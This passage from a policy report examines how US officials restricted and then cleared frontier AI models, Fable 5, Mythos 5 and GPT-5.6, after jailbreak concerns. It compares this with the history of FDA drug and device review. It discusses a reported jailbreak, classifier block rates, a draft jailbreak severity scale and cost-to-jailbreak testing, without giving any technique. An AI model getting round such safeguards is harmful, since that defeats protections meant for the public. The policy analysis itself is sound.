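Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps, beginning with a letter of 26 June (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands), and that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. The letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

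The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. Since the two share one underlying model, Lutnick cannot have based his decision on capability alone. The decision makes sense if "appropriate safeguards" included the choice of customers, because a vetted power grid operator needs less filtering than an anonymous member of the public.

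For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

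The 99 percent figure is reasonable evidence that Anthropic had fixed a known vulnerability. It would make a poor acceptance threshold, because it covers only the technique Amazon had reported, and an attacker would try others. Anthropic also did not state how many attempts the figure was based on. In the Heron example, showing that a failure rate was below 1 percent took 299 attempts with no failures.

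Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is not known to have published that view, and officials had reportedly told it to pause its public reports. The old safeguards were in place when the Commerce Department acted on 12 June. If Anthropic's account is right, the safeguards' general strength cannot explain why Fable 5 was unacceptable that day and acceptable on 30 June.

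Before the US lifted its export controls, one jailbreak had largely stopped working. Anthropic had also promised to give officials expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter of 30 June, which said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. He said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could refer to both the classifier and the promises.

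The standard that best fits these events is that a company must fix a reported jailbreak to officials' satisfaction and cooperate with further testing. Officials cannot have required a model to resist every jailbreak, because Fable 5 returned while Anthropic was openly predicting that people would find more. The record does not show whether the fix would have been enough without the promises to cooperate. Finding out would require another case in which a company offered only one of the two.

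### A scale for grading jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a severity scale with four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | Output that significantly speeds up even experts |
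| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the same technique works on | Success across many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public |

In a fuller draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, the four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another open finding, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

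The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The scale measures marginal risk, which was the basis of Anthropic's argument in June. According to Anthropic, Amazon's jailbreak revealed nothing that weaker models could not find. If so, its capability gain would be zero and it would be rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique was. An official who worried about what else lay behind the safeguards would have to rely on the assessors' discretion to raise the level. Marginal risk may still be the right thing to measure, and Anthropic invited criticism of the draft,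 but a government that adopted the scale would concede much of its case against Fable 5.

The draft does not set a score that should stop a release or force a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic proposed using the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe class, which includes a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity.

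To turn the scale into an acceptance threshold, the review office would have to set a severity limit and also specify how much searching for jailbreaks must be done first, and by whom. The scale grades only jailbreaks that somebody has found, but a release decision also has to allow for undiscovered ones. If the office barred Larch from releasing Heron while any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above remained unfixed, Larch could comply by not searching very hard.

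By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the forum's version grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. He compared it to CVSS, which security teams use to score the severity of software flaws. Organisations that use CVSS decide for themselves which scores require action, and those that adopt a jailbreak scale built on that model must also decide which grades do.

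### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners at first, but the request never became a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

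OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 followed on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the government had approved each of the about 20 companies that received access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the most powerful of the three versions, uses softer wording, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI said it shares names and the government gives feedback. Feedback could mean anything from a comment to a veto, but Axios also reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, which suggests a veto.

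GPT-5.6 Sol was below Cyber Critical, the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The White House offices still asked for a restricted launch, so they used either a lower threshold than OpenAI's or a different measure. OpenAI itself wrote that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases.

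OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a "short-term step" because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But it said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from businesses, the public and people who defend computer networks.

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*) that the government had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public release followed on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. The article does not identify the changes, so it is unclear whether they fixed a specific weakness, as Anthropic's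 new classifier did, or strengthened the safeguards more generally.

It is disputed whether the government made a decision at all. A White House official rejected the words "green light", approval and clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to Executive Order 14409, which authorises no mandatory licensing. That is accurate about the order, but it fits poorly with Lutnick's reported wish for approval across the government and with the vetting of individual customers. OpenAI also faced this request within two weeks of the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, so it had reason to doubt that a refusal would end the matter, though nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. However, Axios's source said that OpenAI had been cooperating since before Anthropic's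 shutdown, and OpenAI itself called the arrangement a way to reach the market sooner.

The denial also makes the criterion harder to identify. If the government granted no permission, no official has to give reasons for it, and competitors have no decision to read.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced opposite defaults during testing. OpenAI said that officials supported its plan for a broad release unless the extra tests raised concerns. After 12 June, no foreign person could use Anthropic's models until Lutnick was satisfied. With no stated threshold, an ambiguous test result leaves the default in place, so the same result could have let GPT-5.6 go ahead and kept Fable 5 off the market.

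In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. The government had restricted both of the models whose safeguards held, which counts against the idea that officials were simply looking for weak safeguards. The restrictions may still have been justified, since Fable 5 had a new classifier by the time of the test, OpenAI had made its changes, and a jailbreak matters more in a model that can do more damage.

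Beyond the severity scale, FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, based on defences that developers already use. This standard could serve as a pass-fail criterion. It would specify which protections a developer must have, but not how much risk is tolerable once they are in place.

### Whether later releases relied on these cases

No one is known to have cited either case as a reason for clearing a later model in 2026, and there is little in them to cite. Lutnick's June letters record his conclusions, but the public passages do not explain how strong the safeguards had to be, and the White House maintains that it never cleared GPT-5.6.

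The cases did set an example in two narrower respects. Officials compared GPT-5.6 to Mythos when they explained why it needed attention, so developers of similarly capable models can expect the same. The letter to Anthropic also became a warning. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores the executive order's process, and that companies now know this. His answer did not cover what result a developer needs when it takes part.

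Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a control in a temporary category of the export list, so that all developers would know which thresholds matter. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
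|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A jailbreak that Amazon reported after release | "Mythos-like" capability, seen in previews before release |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, Anthropic's tests of weaker models, and CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards | Previews for officials, then further CAISI tests during the limited launch |
| Threshold | None published; in practice, a fix for the reported jailbreak, together with promises of cooperation | None published; in practice, no unresolved concerns after testing |
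| Reasons given | None for imposing the controls; "appropriate safeguards" for the partial return of Mythos 5 | Security concerns for the limited launch; none for the general release, which the White House says needed no permission |
| Authority | An "is informed" letter under export control law, with civil and criminal penalties | A request, with no legal order |

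## Can case-by-case decisions become a public standard? The history of drug review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938, but it issued no rule on what counts as proof that a drug works until 1969. It decided thousands of cases in between, so its history is a good test of whether precedent can supply the criteria that a review lacks. The FDA eventually adopted a public standard, but that standard came more from an act of Congress, the existing science of clinical trials, and lawsuits by drug companies than from the agency's earlier decisions.

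### Safety review under the 1938 Act

In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing it on animals or people. The mixture killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the agency's historian, Junod, the act called for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but did not name any. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug.

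The law therefore had an entry trigger, a time limit and a default, but left reviewers to work out what "safe" meant, which they did partly by asking whether a drug worked. Ralph Smith, an FDA medical official in the 1950s, considered a drug unsafe if the possibility of benefit did not offset its potential to kill or injure, according to Junod, who cites a draft of *Reputation and Power*, political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA. Officials used this kind of reasoning to keep worthless cancer and diabetes treatments off the market.

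The company Hynson, Westcott and Dunning applied to sell Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support those claims. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, the agency let the application take effect anyway because the 1938 Act allowed it to judge only safety. By 1962, the FDA had let 9,457 applications take effect, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale.

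### What Congress defined in 1962, and what it left open

Starting in 1958, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry that exposed how weak much of its research was. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer at the time, later recalled that companies gave samples to doctors and submitted the doctors' replies as scientific evidence. A typical reply read, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

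The eight patients in such a letter might have recovered without the drug. A controlled trial addresses this problem by comparing patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, or who take something else. Researchers had shown the value of this method in 1948, when a British trial randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to receive streptomycin or not.

Kefauver's bill passed after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects. The Drug Amendments of 1962 required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. Companies had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which Congress defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

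The amendments set an acceptance threshold. A drug had to have the effect claimed on its label, but it did not have to be better than existing drugs. Congress did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled", however, so the evidence standard was incomplete. According to Junod, the industry agreed to those words without grasping their importance. A government lawyer did understand it, and remarked that the language "gives us all kinds of power".

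The word "substantial" was also open to argument. A Senate committee had chosen it over "preponderant" so that a claim supported by good studies could succeed even if most experts disagreed with it. Drug companies later argued that a drug should therefore pass if a substantial number of experts believed it worked.

For several years the FDA did little to settle these questions in public. Its staff kept their distance from companies designing trials because they feared losing their neutrality when the results came in. A company learned what was acceptable mainly from the letter explaining why the FDA had refused its application, and each letter went to a single company about a single drug. In July 1969, after seven years of individual decisions, a draft report by an FDA study group still found "confusion in industry" about the agency's requirements, which varied even between divisions of the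 same bureau.

### Why agencies may decide cases before they write rules

US law allowed the FDA to work this way. The leading authority is *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the managers of a utility company. While the SEC was considering plans to reorganise the company, the managers bought shares in it that would have given them more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The managers committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them profit from the shares.

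In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an SEC order because the order rested on earlier court decisions that did not support it. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, basing it on the statute and its own experience with reorganisations. In 1947 the Court upheld the new order, accepting that an agency may need to proceed case by case when it could not have foreseen a problem, when it has too little experience to commit itself to a firm rule, or when the problem varies too much for a rule to capture. The Court left the choice between rules and case-by-case decisions mainly to the agency, even though a new principle adopted in a case would apply to past conduct.

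The Court required an agency to give its reasons clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at them, and it allowed judges to uphold a decision only on those reasons. It also said that an agency with the power to write rules should fill gaps in a statute with rules "as much as possible." *Chenery* therefore gives an agency good grounds for starting without a rule, but those grounds weaken as the agency gains experience.

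Lawson and Postell (2024) call the usual reading of the case a serious overreading and argue that the Constitution supports a strong presumption against agencies making law through individual decisions. If courts came to agree, an American AI regulator would have a weaker legal basis for developing its criteria through its first few cases.

### The Drug Efficacy Study

The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market based on safety alone. Companies had two years to gather evidence of effectiveness, after which the FDA could withdraw drugs that lacked it. The agency was fully occupied with new applications, so in June 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council to review the old ones. FDA's *New Drugs* (1966), an order published that July, gave companies 60 days to submit each drug's formula and labels, about five to ten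 key references, and any relevant unpublished data. The order did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

The Academy appointed 180 specialists to 30 panels of six, each covering a field such as anaesthesia, allergy or heart disease. Over two years they reviewed about 16,500 claims made for about 4,000 drug formulations from 237 companies. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study*, they rated every claim separately, so a drug sold for four conditions could receive four different ratings.

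The panels could rely on published research, on information from the FDA or the manufacturer, or on their own "experience and informed judgment", so they could rate a drug effective without a controlled trial. In some fields they had little choice. Two panels reviewed about 300 heart and circulation drugs and found no controlled trials in several categories, according to a 1970 editorial, *Cardiovascular Drugs*.

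| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Effective | The evidence, which could include the panel's own experience, supported the claim |
| Probably effective | The claim was likely to be true but needed more evidence |
| Possibly effective | There was little evidence, and the claim should go unless the company promptly started studies |
| Ineffective | No acceptable evidence supported the claim |
| Effective, but | The drug worked, but better, safer or more convenient drugs had replaced it, or its claims were vague or misleading |
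| Ineffective as a fixed combination | There was no substantial reason to believe that each ingredient contributed to the effect |

The panels began with the first four ratings and added the last two when they reviewed drugs that did not fit. The "effective, but" rating also needed clarifying, so the Academy held a meeting about it in April 1971, and panels re-evaluated the drugs that had received it. Working through cases helped the panels discover distinctions that the original guidelines had missed.

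The panels rated only about 7 percent of the drugs ineffective or ineffective as fixed combinations. They found 434, or about 11 percent of 4,000, effective for every use their makers claimed. Most drugs fell between these groups, so what happened to them depended on how the FDA treated the middle ratings. The agency gave companies six months to find better evidence for a "possibly effective" claim and twelve months for a "probably effective" one, with extensions in some cases.

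### Panalba and the first regulation

The FDA's attempt to act on the findings soon led to a fight over Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin. According to *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969), the drug brought in 12 percent of the domestic gross income of its maker, Upjohn, which said that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed it. All 30 members of the five panels on infections concluded that such combinations should leave the market. None worked better than its ingredients used separately, and each exposed patients to the side effects of an extra drug. The FDA expected about one in five Panalba patients to have an allergic or similar reaction to the novobiocin.

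In March 1969 an FDA inspector found studies in Upjohn's files that the company should have submitted years earlier. In one, 50 people with pneumonia took either Panalba or tetracycline alone, and neither they nor the investigators knew which. Panalba worked no better than tetracycline alone. Doctors who prescribed Panalba had presumably seen many patients recover, but without a comparison they could not tell that the tetracycline in it was responsible.

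Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, intervened on Upjohn's behalf after a congressman from the company's home town took up its cause. Mintz calls the intervention abortive. The case shows that a powerful company could find political support, but that it was hard to help the company quietly when outside specialists had put a unanimous verdict in writing and two congressional subcommittees were watching. Still, the FDA did not fully follow the specialists on novobiocin. It left the drug on sale by itself, with a severe warning, for infections that safer drugs could not treat, even though a panel had voted 6 to 0 against the injectable form and 5 to 1 against the oral form.

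Upjohn went to court and demanded a hearing, during which Panalba would have stayed on the market. In July 1969 the judge held that the company had no automatic right to a hearing, but barred the FDA from stopping sales until 30 days after the agency had ruled on Upjohn's objections. A second court gave another manufacturer similar protection. Both courts questioned the FDA's refusal to consider doctors' documented experience and its practice of granting hearings only to companies that had already proved their case to the agency. The FDA still had thousands of drugs to deal with and could not go through a court fight like this over each one.

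On 19 September 1969 the FDA issued a regulation that defined an adequate and well-controlled study. The regulation excluded other clinical evidence as irrelevant and denied a hearing to any company that had no qualifying study. According to Junod, a company needed positive results from at least two studies to avoid losing approval without a hearing. The regulation took effect at once, without prior notice or public comment.

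The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, whose members made more than 90 percent of the country's prescription drugs, sued over the regulation. The FDA argued that it needed no comment period because the regulation only spelled out what the law had required since 1962. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970), Judge Latchum of the federal court in Delaware rejected this argument and blocked the regulation.

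Latchum found ample evidence that the FDA's practice had been looser than the regulation. An FDA rule of 1964 let companies advertise older drugs on the basis of well-documented clinical experience, and officials had assured the industry that they would consider such experience when judging effectiveness. The agency's 1966 request for data had been broad, and the Academy's panels had relied on evidence other than controlled trials. The regulation therefore cannot have summarized existing precedent.

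### The 1970 regulation and its approval by the Supreme Court

The FDA published its proposal again on 17 February 1970 and invited comments. Two trade associations, fifteen companies and one professor of pharmacology replied. The final regulation followed on 8 May, 80 days after the proposal. It required a study report to contain:

- a clear statement of the study's objectives
- a method of choosing suitable patients and assigning them to comparable groups in a way that minimised bias
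- an explanation of how the investigators observed and recorded results, and how they limited bias
- a comparison with no treatment, a placebo, another active drug or the past course of the disease
- a summary of how the investigators analysed the data

The rules had changed little in substance since September, but they now accepted clinical experience as supporting evidence and allowed the FDA to waive criteria that did not suit a particular study. The manufacturers' association sued again. Latchum (1970) upheld the new rules in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*. He noted that the association largely agreed that the criteria were scientifically sound for new drugs but objected to applying them to old ones.

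The regulation set no minimum number of patients or size of benefit. Latchum pointed out that a study could satisfy every item and still be invalid, for instance because the investigators had chosen the wrong patients. In the Heron example, this would be like explaining how to run and report a proper series of attacks without saying how many takeovers were too many. The FDA could manage without a numerical cutoff because Congress had already set a basic threshold, that a drug must do what its label claims. Reviewers still had to decide whether the benefit justified the side effects.

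The dispute reached the Supreme Court through a case about the drug Lutrexin. An Academy panel had found the company's claims inappropriate or unsupported, and the FDA withdrew approval without a hearing. In 1972 the Fourth Circuit ordered a hearing in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson*. Ten years after Congress chose the word "substantial", courts were still working out how much evidence it required, and the Fourth Circuit described it as a milder term than "preponderant" that referred to a responsible body of qualified opinion.

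In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court approved the FDA's regulation. It found the strict criteria "amply justified" by the history of the 1962 law, which showed that Congress distrusted doctors' impressions, however sincere. The FDA could deny a hearing to a company that had no study meeting the criteria. The Court warned that "only paralysis would result" if the agency had to fight over each drug in court. But the published criteria also let the justices check the FDA's decision, and Hynson won a hearing because a majority thought it had submitted enough evidence.

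The programme eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market. The standard continued to change after that. The number of trials behind a typical approval fell, and in June 2026 the FDA issued a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which interprets the 1962 phrase "substantial evidence".

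### Whether the FDA's discretion delayed useful drugs

By the mid-1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that FDA review kept valuable medicines from American patients. One example is Triazure, a treatment for severe psoriasis. In December 1969 a small company, Calbiochem, applied to sell it. The FDA asked for more data, including tests of whether it caused cancer, and refused approval two years later, saying that 132 patients were too few to establish safety. Calbiochem could not have found the required number in the 1970 regulation, which dealt with effectiveness.

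The FDA later approved Triazure, then withdrew it in the 1970s after linking it to dangerous blood clots. The agency's earlier refusal to approve it had kept some patients from a treatment they badly wanted, but the reviewers had been right to worry about how little was known of its risks.

The wider evidence is also mixed. US companies appeared to test far fewer new compounds in people in the mid-1960s than before, but the figures covered too few years before 1963 to show how much of the fall the 1962 law caused.

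Carpenter's history argues that much of the FDA's power came from its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a harmful drug visibly damages that reputation, whereas few people notice the patients who suffer because a good drug arrives late. Officials with wide discretion may therefore delay approval by asking for one more study, even when the expected benefit of waiting is small.

However, some of the lost time came from uncertainty about the criteria, and clearer criteria could reduce it. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official whom Junod quotes, said that badly designed trials waste resources and delay treatments. After the complaints about drug lag, officials became more willing to meet companies before their final trials. In the late 1970s the FDA also worked with outside advisers and industry on nearly 30 guidelines for particular drug classes, such as drugs for ulcers, depression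 and angina.

A clear standard can still take a lot of skilled work to meet. The manufacturers' association argued in 1970 that there were too few trained investigators to retest every old drug, and the Academy's final report largely supported this claim. Latchum added that retesting drugs the panels had found effective would take researchers away from new treatments. The same could happen in AI if skilled testers repeat checks on old models instead of examining new ones.

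### Whether AI review can develop in the same way

By 1969, an estimated five identical or similar drugs were on sale for every drug with an approved application, and the FDA applied its findings on the original to the whole group. AI reviewers have far fewer models to compare, and because abilities change from one model to the next, a developer might learn little about Heron's successor from a decision that Heron was safe enough.

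This obstacle may be smaller than it looks. The 1970 regulation covered drugs as different as painkillers and antibiotics because it dealt with methods of testing. AI reviewers could likewise specify how many attacks to run, how much time and money testers must spend looking for jailbreaks, and whether the safeguards should be on. Larch would then know what counted as a valid test, even if it still did not know the pass mark.

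Such a rule would rest on less settled science than the FDA's did. By 1970 researchers had been refining randomised trials for more than twenty years, and even the companies that sued accepted the basic principles. In June 2026 AI reviewers still had no agreed scale for jailbreaks. *Chenery* would support deciding case by case while the science develops, provided the reviewers explained their decisions.

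The Academy's panel reports eventually appeared word for word in the Federal Register. In a 1972 notice there, the FDA used such findings to identify a claim that lacked substantial evidence. It told companies they could keep their approvals by deleting the claim, and warned makers of related drugs that the decision might affect them too. A competitor could read the notice and change its own label. So far, the public record on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 contains very little explanation and nothing comparable for competitors to act on.

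The Academy's panels considered unpublished company data, and the FDA published the panels' conclusions. National security is a stronger reason for secrecy than most drug companies could offer, but an AI reviewer could similarly announce that a model failed because one technique worked across many kinds of attack, without describing the technique. Prompt publication would also help. More than six months after the FDA received the panels' reports, it had not released all of them, and companies could not tell which drugs needed new trials.

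Outside experts already take part in AI review, but the public knows what they found on Fable 5 mainly from Anthropic. The Academy's specialists answered to neither the FDA nor the manufacturers, and the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969) lists them by name. Several panels also wrote general statements for whole classes of drugs, including criteria for judging treatments for nausea and angina. A standing panel could do the same for AI safeguards before any agency was ready to set a threshold, but its ratings would not replace that threshold. The Academy's panels had relied partly on experience, so the manufacturers feared that the FDA might withdraw even drugs the panels had rated effective.

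Rulemaking doesn't have to take long either. The FDA went from proposal to final regulation in 80 days, and the agencies that designed the framework under Executive Order 14409 had 60 days. The law may not require public comment on a voluntary framework, but comments could have shown the agencies which parts developers and outside researchers found unclear.

Litigation would be harder to reproduce. Upjohn and the manufacturers' association sued because the FDA could take their products off the market, and their lawsuits let judges examine the agency's reasoning. A voluntary AI review gives a developer no refusal to challenge. The export controls on Fable 5 had legal force, but Congress has exempted export control decisions from much of the ordinary law of judicial review. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after a customer sued over them, which may have left the court with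 nothing to decide.

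## How does an unstated threshold drift? The history of device review

In 1962 Congress gave drug reviewers a basic threshold, that a drug must do what its label claims. For most medical devices, a 1976 law instead let a company sell a new device if it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but Congress did not define that phrase. Companies then compared new devices with recent ones, which had reached the market by comparison with older ones. Many of these chains began with a device that nobody had reviewed.

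### A temporary test that became permanent

In 1970 a government study group linked medical devices to 10,000 injuries over ten years, 751 of them fatal. According to O'Reilly (2019), in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, pacemaker failures a few years later pushed Congress to act. O'Reilly was the junior member of the industry team that negotiated the Medical Device Amendments of 1976.

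The law sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, had to meet only general rules, such as those on manufacturing. Class II devices, such as hearing aids, also had to meet performance standards, which the FDA was supposed to write. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, needed premarket approval, which required their makers to give the FDA evidence that the devices were safe and effective.

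Under section 510(k), a company had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new device. If the device was substantially equivalent to one on sale before 28 May 1976, called the predicate, it joined the predicate's class and could be sold under the same conditions. A device with no equivalent went into class III automatically. Congress also let some class III devices use the 510(k) route until the FDA had time to demand full applications for them.

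O'Reilly does not remember why the negotiators chose the words "substantial equivalence", but suspects they came from patent law. Patent lawyers soon objected, because an inventor who called a device equivalent to an old one might seem to admit that it was not original. The congressman behind the bill wrote to the FDA that the words did not have their patent meaning, but Congress left their medical meaning open.

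The cutoff date also had little to do with safety. O'Reilly's employer, Procter & Gamble, sent a few cases of hospital supplies from its Memphis factory to a customer 38 minutes away in Mississippi. The shipment was legal, and because it crossed a state line before the deadline, the products counted as old and never needed clearance.

The negotiators saw the comparison as a "temporary bridge" to market while the FDA classified devices and wrote standards. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) also describes it as a short-term expedient. But the FDA lacked the money and staff for the permanent system. It estimated that a single performance standard would take 40 staff years to develop and that each premarket approval application would take 1,200 hours to review.

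*FDA's 510(k) Operations Could Be Improved* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that after more than a decade the FDA had not completed any performance standards and had called for full applications for only 9 of about 150 types of older class III devices. Companies had brought roughly 36,000 new or modified devices to market after FDA review, 94 percent of them by showing substantial equivalence. Substantial equivalence was meant as a stopgap, but it had become the main acceptance threshold because the FDA had not put its replacement in place.

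### Defining equivalence after the fact

A 1976 House committee report gave some guidance, but it could be read as requiring premarket approval for any change in a device's materials, design or energy source, or only for changes that could affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA chose the looser reading, but its reviewers had no formal written guidance on how to apply it until June 1986.

That year's guidance, FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, set out a series of questions. Reviewers first asked whether the new device had the same intended use as its predicate. If it also had the same technology, they cleared it. If the technology differed in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness, they asked whether the difference raised new types of questions, whether accepted methods existed to answer them, and whether data showed that the device was no worse than its predicate.

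The FDA illustrated the questions with past decisions. It had cleared electrocardiographs with digital displays, because the only issue was whether they showed the heart's signals as accurately as analogue displays, and a bench test could settle that. It had refused to treat a catheter for the spinal canal as equivalent to a similar one for blood vessels, because the new use could injure the spinal cord.

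The memorandum turned precedent into written criteria. The FDA said it described practices that had developed over many years, and it stayed in force until FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) replaced it. GAO looked at more than 1,000 notifications but could not tell whether reviewers had followed those practices consistently, because the reasons for decisions were too poorly documented. In several cases, a reviewer had noted that a device raised new safety questions, but the FDA did not find the device non-equivalent, even though the guidance required that finding.

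GAO accepted that the FDA's policy matched the looser reading, but Leflar (1989) argued in *Public Accountability and Medical Device Regulation* that the agency had illegally departed from the system of public accountability Congress had designed.

Congress finally defined substantial equivalence in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the company must also show that it is "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device" and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The definition largely followed the FDA's 1986 questions. The act also ended the rule that let a company start selling if the FDA did not respond within 90 days.

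Another change in the 1990 act made long chains official. Until then, the predicate had to be a pre-1976 device or a later one that the FDA had formally moved to a lower class. Companies could compare a new device with a recently cleared one, but the FDA treated the similarity only as evidence that both were equivalent to the older predicate. After 1990, a recently cleared device could itself be the predicate.

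This was a sensible response to GAO, which had pointed out that the 1976 baseline was freezing technology and that the FDA had to clear a device that matched a 1976 product even if better ones were now on sale. GAO hoped that a current baseline would let the FDA refuse inferior devices. That would work if reviewers compared each new device with the best one available, but the 1990 definition requires equivalence to only one legally marketed device, which the company chooses.

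### How small steps add up

GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) noted that, under the 1990 rules, a company could compare a device in 2008 with the "20th iteration" of one on sale before 1976. If each iteration is slightly riskier than the one before, the increases compound.

Suppose the first device fails in 4 of every 100 patients within five years, and each later device fails 10 percent more often than its predicate. After *n* steps, the device fails in 4 × 1.1ⁿ of every 100 patients.

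| Steps from the first device | Failures per 100 patients | Multiple of the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

A new device is supposed to be as safe as its predicate, and Congress never allowed companies an extra 10 percent of risk. But small differences are hard to detect. A trial would need about 39,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling a failure rate of 4.4 percent from one of 4 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Most 510(k) submissions need no clinical data. A reviewer could therefore apply the definition honestly at every step and still let the risk rise.

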